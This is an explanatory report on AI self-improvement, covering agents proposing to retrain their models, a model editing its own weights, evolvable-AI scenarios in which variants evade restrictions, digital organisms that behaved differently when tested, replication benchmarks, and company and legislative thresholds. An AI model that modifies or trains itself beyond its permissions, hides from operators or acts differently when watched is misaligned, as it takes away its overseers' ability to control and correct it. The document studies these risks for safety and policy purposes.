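Agents were more likely to propose training when they had the tools and the weights, and less likely when the application had an obvious alternative fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The experiments show that this step is possible in a permissive environment, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. They also tested only single repairs, so they don't show whether changes to the models would accumulate over many rounds of mutation and selection.

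A separate experiment tested whether a model can improve itself by editing its weights directly. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at six American universities gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, a set of graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. In each session, the model could test an edit up to 20 times and then submit or withdraw it.

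Under the researchers' second set of rules, three of the eight reported sessions ended in a submitted edit and five in a withdrawal. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The other two raised it by 4.0 and 0.5 points, though the 0.5-point gain could have been luck. Three smaller versions of the model made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the experiment did not test whether one gain would help the model make the next. The experiment has not been peer-reviewed, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

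Many agents cannot modify the model they run on. An agent that uses a model through another company's interface has no access to the weights, although it might be able to switch to a different model. The risk is greater inside the companies that make the models. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents there have an insider's access to code, data and models, and that someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence later systems. Irregular recommends controlling both whether an agent may modify a model and how the result is evaluated and approved. A self-modifying agent with permission to edit its harness would then need separate permission to train a model.

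### Variants that spread or persist

In the loops described so far, a score or a reviewer determines which versions continue. In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry and colleagues consider what could happen if nobody decides. They discuss evolvable AI, meaning systems that replicate, vary and undergo selection. They argue that evolution requires no genes or living cells, only information that can be copied and changed, with some versions leaving more copies than others.

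The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes the paper's two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, developers choose what counts as success, pick the best variants and control their reproduction, much as farmers breed cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, variants compete for computing power and other resources, and those that spread, persist or evade restrictions leave more copies, whether or not anyone wants these traits.

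The Darwin Gödel Machine is close to the breeder scenario, because its researchers set the score and the rules for choosing parents. Hiding from its operators would not help an agent unless it also raised the agent's score. Szathmáry and colleagues consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, but they do not think it is safe. A farmer can select cows for more milk because milk does not help a cow escape, but selecting AI systems for greater cognitive ability could improve the same ability that people rely on to stay in control.

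Their evidence for the ecosystem scenario comes largely from simulations. In Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time, and nobody gave them a goal. Parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. In Avida, a later system that kept organisms in separate memory spaces and rewarded them for logic tasks, competition between hosts and parasites led to more complex functions.

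Something similar can happen when a person does the selecting. Ofria was acting as a breeder, but selection outside his test environment still favoured the fastest replicators, and his organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever they were in the test. These are simple programs in small worlds, and they can copy themselves far more easily than an AI agent that needs a large model and expensive hardware.

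An AI ecosystem could cause great harm without hostile intent. Szathmáry and colleagues give the example of cyanobacteria, whose photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier organisms. They also expect AI to evolve faster than living things, because a system can pass what it has learned to its descendants and borrow useful parts from other systems, as bacteria share drug-resistance genes. Language models can also search existing code for a function they need instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

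Independent survival is the step that has not yet succeeded. Known agents cannot fully replicate themselves, and people still provide the machines, power and maintenance. Platforms like RepliBench can test abilities that replication would require, such as acquiring resources or installing a copy of the agent, but an agent that passes each test separately might still be unable to combine these abilities when it meets resistance.

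The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that designers still control most AI evolution, so it resembles domestication. Szathmáry and colleagues reply that open-weights models already pass among many people and are selected at several stages, and that later models inherit changes made to earlier ones. This does differ from a laboratory loop, because no single developer can recall all the copies of a public model. But people choose most of those copies because they find them useful. The danger that Szathmáry and colleagues describe depends on variants that succeed by evading human selection, and so far their clearest examples of these are digital organisms.

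### Which loops need stronger safeguards

There is no accepted rule for when self-improvement calls for stronger controls. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, found no agreed signals even for when to monitor it more closely. It started the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, whose aims include setting thresholds for action and procedures for escalating concerns about systems that can modify their own behaviour. Krystal Jackson, who leads the project, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to distinguish true recursive self-improvement from routine development, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

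The danger often comes from a combination of abilities, so it makes sense to ask how a system is configured. To replace its model, Irregular's agent needed the weights, the training tools and a way to install the result. A loop that edits prompts in a sandbox and waits for approval therefore needs less protection than one that can train and install its successor, even if the first currently improves faster.

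Developers have mostly set thresholds by what a model can do. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists safety policies from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon that address risks from AI doing AI research. Anthropic's threshold is instead based on speed and applies when AI assistance doubles the pace of progress. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

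Anthropic's assessment against this threshold changed quickly in 2026. In August it did not believe that its models had reached it. In September, according to thezvi, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

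Both judgments can be correct, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. Acting before a model clearly crosses the line makes sense if the safeguards take months to build. But METR thinks it plausible that the models of July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though the company believed at the time that they had not. That threshold is hard to apply in time because it depends on estimating what progress would have been without AI.

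Another approach is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer then has to justify going ahead, rather than critics having to justify stopping. The argument still needs independent scrutiny. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey it cited had too small a sample, and its questions were too coarse, to provide much evidence about the level of risk. METR found that the report's argument had not shown the risk to be low, but did not claim that the risk was high.

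OpenAI has called for stronger obligations on companies, including itself. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that AI development should go only as fast as confidence in safety allows. He suggested that voluntary policies might have to become mandatory standards, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies involved, according to Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. OpenAI also said that it did not yet know how to "safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

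*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they include independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable.

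Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a wait of 14 days per generation far too short, and supposes that a runaway process might take six more generations of models. Over six generations, a 14-day wait adds 84 days, while a wait of 60 to 90 days adds 12 to 18 months. The benefit of a delay also depends on how people use it. Two weeks might be enough to find an obvious fault, but not one that appears only after long use, and a wait does not by itself require anyone to stop if they find something wrong.

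Others disagree about whether to slow down at all. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence that AI research is becoming automated, but less evidence that this will greatly accelerate progress or create severe risks. They recommend that governments prepare thresholds now. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

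As of early December 2026, the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, the mandatory standards and the ban were all proposals. Anthropic's 14-day wait was a voluntary experiment, and the companies wrote their own research thresholds and could revise them. Anthropic's statement to investors has legal weight because a company can face penalties for misleading investors. This gives Anthropic a reason to report accurately whether it has met its threshold, but does not require it to slow down.
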